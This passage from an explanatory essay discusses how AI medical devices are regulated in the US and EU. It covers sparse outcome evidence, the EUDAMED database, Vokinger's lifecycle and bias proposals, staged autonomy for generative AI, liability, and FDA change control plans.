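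The title claims somewhat more than the method can support. The count would miss any trial that a manufacturer never registered or that the FDA's summary doesn't link to. Abulibdeh and colleagues also didn't examine devices without AI, so they can't tell whether AI devices are worse in this respect than medical devices in general. And not every product needs such a trial. It would be odd to require a study of death rates for a program that removes noise from a scan, and Youssef and colleagues classed 200 of the 298 radiology devices on the FDA's list in October 2023 as systems for managing and processing images.

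Even so, a different method produced a similar result. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's own summaries for 691 devices. Three summaries reported patient outcomes, and six reported a randomised trial. An undercount might miss a few dozen good trials, but it is unlikely to miss a thousand. For programs that influence a diagnosis, doctors usually know how often the software agrees with an expert or a biopsy, but they seldom know whether patients do better because of it.

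### The call for public registers

Muehlematter and colleagues recommended a comprehensive public database of CE-marked devices and fuller FDA summaries that make clear whether a product uses AI. These changes would have saved the researchers much of their searching, but they would mainly help hospitals and doctors who want to know what they are buying.

The FDA has since begun to publish a list of AI devices. The agency compiles it largely from the public summaries and warns that it is not exhaustive, so a product described as vaguely as SnoreSounds could still be missing from it. Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had a summary giving both sensitivity (the share of sick people the device correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears).

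Muehlematter and colleagues expected EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, to be fully operational in 2022, but it took much longer. According to *EUDAMED*, a page from the Austrian regulator BASG, the database has six modules and a public website, and companies have had to use the first four modules since 28 May 2026. These cover companies, devices, certificates from notified bodies, and market surveillance. The surveillance module is for authorities only, according to BASG's *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025).

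According to DNV's guide for manufacturers, *EUDAMED mandatory use*, older devices still on sale had to be in the database by 28 November 2026, and notified bodies have until 28 May 2027 to add the older certificates. Anyone repeating the 2021 study now could start from one European register instead of six national ones and a news archive.

However, when the EU made the register's first modules mandatory, those for safety incidents and clinical studies were still to come, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU triggers mandatory Eudamed use for diagnostics and medtech from May 2026* (2025) reported. The Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. Of the 240 European devices in the 2021 study, two were in class III. A cardiologist in Lyon can now look up whether a device has a certificate, but for most AI devices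 would still have to ask the manufacturer how well the device works.

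## How does Vokinger think medical AI should be regulated?

In the 2022 interview with Gull, Vokinger called the regulation of AI a "balancing act" between giving people access to useful technology and protecting them from avoidable harm. She would ask manufacturers for better evidence before a device goes on sale and for closer checks once doctors use it. In return, manufacturers could make many improvements without a new application.

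Vokinger argued for stricter rules in *Doctor Digital*, a 2020 University of Zurich article by Ganz. The law puts diagnostic software in the same broad category as bandages and hospital beds, where the approval process is much less strict than for drugs. Yet Vokinger said a software error could do as much damage as some drugs' side effects. She also doubted that a single approval with no end date suits software whose algorithms keep changing.

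### A device that changes after approval

In August 2017, Vokinger and several colleagues published an article about AI in medicine in the Swiss law journal Jusletter. She later cited it to support the point that Europe has no separate regulatory route for AI devices.

The lack of a special route need not be a problem for a locked model, which always gives the same answer to the same input. The tests a regulator saw before approval still describe the product a year later. With continual learning, a model updates itself from new data after it has entered use, so the earlier tests no longer reliably describe it.

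Take the smart electrocardiogram again. Suppose the approved version detects 85 per cent of heart attacks in both men and women. A new hospital then starts using it, most of the hospital's heart patients are men, and the model retrains itself on their records. Tests on 1,000 people having heart attacks might give these results before and after:

| Heart attacks detected | Approved version | After retraining |
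|---|---|---|
| 700 men | 595 (85%) | 665 (95%) |
| 300 women | 255 (85%) | 225 (75%) |
| All 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 890 (89%) |

The model has improved overall, but it now misses 75 of the women instead of 45. Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim (2021) explain how this can happen in *Mitigating bias in machine learning for medicine*. Ordinary training optimizes a model's average performance, so the model may become more accurate for the majority but less accurate for a group that supplies few of the cases. The original approval does not reveal this problem because it covered an earlier version of the model.

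### The lifecycle proposal

Writing in JAMA in 2019, Hwang, Kesselheim and Vokinger proposed in *Lifecycle Regulation of Artificial Intelligence– and Machine Learning–Based Software Devices in Medicine* that oversight should continue throughout a device's life. A year earlier, the FDA had cleared the first AI program that makes screening decisions without a clinician's interpretation, a test for diabetic eye disease. The three researchers developed the proposal in a 2022 book chapter, *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*.

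The chapter examines how fourteen AI products passed FDA review in 2017 and 2018. One of them, Arterys Oncology DL, helps to diagnose liver and lung cancer. Its chain of predicates runs back through heart-imaging software from 1998 to devices on the market before 1976, and the clearance decision contains no information about clinical validation. A new program with an old predicate need not use old medicine, so Ganz's description of such software as resting on outdated medical findings from the 1970s goes a little too far.

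Vokinger and her co-authors want better evidence at the start. Devices that predict, diagnose or treat should ideally go through prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and the trials should measure outcomes that matter to patients. The amount of testing would depend on the device's risk. They argue that this could also speed up adoption, because doctors and patients would trust the products more. They draw a comparison with self-driving cars, which may be safer than human drivers on average, yet a pedestrian's death caused great alarm. The argument is plausible, but few companies are likely to run such trials unless a regulator requires them, because one company pays for a trial while the whole field benefits from the trust.

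Some changes made to a program after approval would fall within a "safe harbor" and not necessarily need premarket review. Manufacturers and regulators would draw up the list of these changes together. A change in performance could qualify if the intended use and type of input stay the same and the manufacturer agrees that it poses no safety risk to patients. A program that went from aiding a diagnosis to giving a definitive one could need a new review.

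The retrained electrocardiogram would probably qualify. It reads the same signals for the same purpose, and its maker could point to better overall results. The proposal therefore depends heavily on two safeguards. One is a regular audit, built into the device, that uses data from everyday practice to measure outcomes chosen at approval. The other is an automatic expiry date, perhaps after five years, which would make the regulator review all the accumulated changes together.

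An audit would reveal the problem in the example only if somebody had decided at approval to count women separately. An expiry date might come years too late for the women affected. It would also create a lot of work. If all 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list stayed on the market, five-year terms would mean more than 300 renewals a year, about the number of new authorisations in 2025. Europe's Medical Device Regulation already limits a notified body's certificate to five years.

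The authors also want manufacturers to disclose how a device works and how it has changed, and to report each year on the data they collect. They want the FDA's summaries to state whether a device's algorithm is locked or adaptive. Philips, for instance, promoted its image-management system Illumeo as "adaptive", but the FDA's summary doesn't explicitly mention this.

### Bias at every stage

In January 2021 the FDA published its first action plan for AI software, based on overseeing products throughout their lifecycle. In the plan, the agency acknowledged that its traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies", as *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* notes. Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim discussed the plan that June in *Continual Learning in Medical Devices*.

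They don't want regulators to keep every model unchanged. In their paper on bias, published two months later, they suggest that continual learning might reduce a model's systematic errors, provided the model keeps what it has already learned. That condition is hard to meet because training on new cases can overwrite what a neural network learned from old ones. But a model that never changes can also become unsafe if it is used at a hospital whose patients differ from those in its training data.

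The paper follows a model from the first dataset to the clinic:

| Stage | How bias can enter | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Some groups of patients are rare or missing | More varied data, and disclosure of patients' age, gender, race and ethnicity |
| Building the model | The model learns to fit the average patient | Mathematical corrections, such as using cases from rare groups more often |
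| Testing | Good overall results hide errors in some groups | Separate results for each group, and a check on how the model reaches its answers |
| Use in practice | Patients differ from the training data, or the model's own results change how doctors work | Monitoring of patients, their risks and the model's performance in each group |

The last row adds monitoring of each group of patients, which the audit in the lifecycle proposal lacked. If the electrocardiogram's maker had to do this, it would see the fall in women's results soon after the update.

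More data will not fix every bias. Vokinger and colleagues describe a commercial program that used health costs to measure how sick people were. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the program wrongly rated the Black patients as healthier. More records of the same kind would have repeated the error, because the problem was using cost to measure sickness.

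The paper's most demanding suggestion is that high-risk systems might be better limited to models whose internal logic a user can understand, because software that explains an opaque model after the fact can be inaccurate. Applied strictly, this limit would exclude many programs that read medical images, since these often have millions of parameters.

*Künstliche Intelligenz* (Braun Binder, Burri and colleagues, 2021), which Vokinger co-wrote the same summer, sets a lower standard. Under it, a doctor must be able to judge how reliable a program's reading of a scan is, but doesn't need to know enough to build the program. It will usually be enough to tell a patient that AI contributed to the diagnosis. This standard seems more workable, since doctors already prescribe drugs that good trials support even when nobody fully understands how they work.

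In 2021, Vokinger and Urs Gasser also compared American and European plans for medical AI. The United States leaves AI regulation to the federal agency responsible for each field, whereas the European Commission had just proposed the AI Act, a single law for many sectors. According to *The Intersection of ChatGPT, Clinical Medicine, and Medical Education*, medical AI in the EU must satisfy both that act and the Medical Device Regulation. Switzerland had no comparable bill. Braun Binder and colleagues urged its legislature to start work soon and warned that Swiss companies could lose access to the EU market if Swiss rules differed too much from the EU's.

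### Should AI train like a doctor?

A safe harbor works only if a device has a fixed purpose. Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to almost any request, often doesn't have one. One chatbot may summarise a patient's record, suggest a diagnosis and draft a letter, so it is hard to tell when its intended use has changed.

In a 2025 article in NEJM AI, Vokinger, Derek Soled and Raja-Elie Abdulnour proposed regulating generative AI the way competency-based medical education trains doctors. Young doctors progress when they have shown that they can do a task, not just when a set number of months has passed. They may start by watching, then work with a supervisor in the room, later with one on call, and finally alone. A generative model would likewise gain autonomy in stages, with assessment throughout.

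If a program answers patients' questions, for example, doctors might at first compare its drafts with their own replies and send only their own. Later they could approve each draft before it went out, and later still check only a sample. Permission to answer questions about appointments would not extend to changing a dose. The advantage is that a regulator wouldn't have to foresee every use at approval, because evidence would build up task by task.

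A trainee who can manage a difficult case can usually manage an easy one, so an examiner can infer a good deal from a few observations. That inference is less reliable for language models, because one that passes a medical exam may still get a simple dose wrong. A regulator would therefore need to test a model on many more tasks. Automation makes this practical, since a program can work through ten thousand test cases overnight.

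A company can also replace a model at any time, whereas a trainee remains the same person. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns that evidence for one version doesn't automatically support a modified one. Autonomy would have to be granted to a particular version, and a large update might send the model back a stage. The stakes are also higher, because a faulty update can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that installs it.

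It isn't clear who would assess the models. Senior doctors assess trainees whom they see at work every day, and they don't profit when a trainee passes. A manufacturer knows its model best but wants to sell it, and a regulator doesn't see it in use on the ward. Hospitals do, but a small one may not have the staff to test it properly.

Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) argue in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* that regulators should assess the whole system in which the software operates, including the people who use it. The trainee analogy fits this view rather well, since a ward assessment shows how a trainee works with others. The view also implies that software that passes an assessment in one hospital might not pass in another.

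Software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why outside assessors matter. Liu (2026) recounts in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* that an external study overturned the performance claims for a widely used model, and the manufacturer later replaced it. By the time of the study, hospitals already relied on the model. Under a staged scheme, such a study could, if funded, take place before wide use.

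Liu also points out that lifecycle tools alone do not determine who must respond when a device no longer fits clinical reality. When a trainee makes a mistake, the supervisor and the hospital share responsibility, while a fully trained doctor is personally responsible for their own mistakes. A model can't take on that personal responsibility, however well it performs.

Braun Binder and colleagues examined this gap in Swiss law, mainly with automated driving in mind. Swiss product liability law is designed for a physical object that the maker sells once and no longer influences, and it excludes defects that arise after the sale. They argue that the maker of a learning system should not avoid liability so readily, because it created the danger by building in the ability to learn and can't claim that nobody could have known of the risk. But they think it appropriate to hold the user liable if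 the user's own training of the system caused the harmful error. By that reasoning, a hospital that retrains a program on its own patients' data would take on some of the risk, and might well prefer a locked model.

Bressman and colleagues take the comparison with doctors further and propose licensing clinical AI. A licence would set a clear threshold, and an authority could withdraw it. But the threat of losing a licence deters doctors because it would end their careers. Software can't be deterred this way, so the penalty would have to fall on the company, which the FDA can already order to recall a dangerous device. In the United States, individual states license doctors, and if they licensed AI the same way, fifty boards could reach different decisions about the same program.

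A medical licence covers a very wide range of work, on the assumption that doctors know when to call a colleague. That assumption is risky for a language model. Staged autonomy is better here because it can be limited to particular tasks and never has to end in full independence.

### What regulators have done since

The FDA now has something close to a safe harbor, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will validate them and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In the electrocardiogram example, the plan might allow retraining as long as detection stays at 85 per cent or better in both sexes. The update, with 75 per cent for women, would not meet that condition.

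Vokinger and her co-authors wanted an industry-wide list of permitted changes, but the FDA authorises a separate plan for each device. Such a plan can set limits that suit the product, but every manufacturer has to write one and the FDA has to review it. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the agency issued draft guidance in April 2023 and a largely similar final version in 2024. Another draft, from August 2024, applies the same idea to devices without AI.

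Before the final guidance, manufacturers seldom reported updates. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding that only 2 per cent of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. Some updates may have gone unreported, but the figure suggests that continual learning was not yet common.

Change control plans may not quickly alter this. According to *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, companies can't easily predict, when they apply, which changes they will need. They may therefore write plans too broad to restrict much, or go without a plan if writing one takes too much work.

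In 2025 the FDA also asked industry for feedback on how to monitor AI devices already in use, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025). The agency noted that many AI devices are evaluated mainly through tests on past data and fixed benchmarks, which were not designed to predict behaviour in changing clinical conditions. This is close to Vokinger's case for audits, but the request does not require manufacturers to monitor their devices.

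The FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support partly concerns software that does not count as a medical device. It emphasises that health professionals should be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. Lifecycle rules for devices don't apply to such software, so their scope depends on which software the FDA counts as a device.

The FDA put forward the basic idea before Vokinger did. It published a discussion paper on modifications to AI software in April 2019, seven months before the JAMA article, and the 2022 chapter repeatedly cites that discussion paper. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* cites two of Vokinger's 2021 papers where it describes the move towards lifecycle oversight. This shows that other researchers read them, but not that they led to any of these changes.

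The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. According to *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, it requires providers of high-risk systems to have quality management, technical documentation, automatic logs and monitoring after sale. In *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) summarize the contrast between the US and EU approaches as "US agility and EU accountability".

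The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the European duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Medical devices probably come under the later date, which the Commission had proposed for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Meanwhile, device makers must still follow the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own requirements for monitoring after sale.
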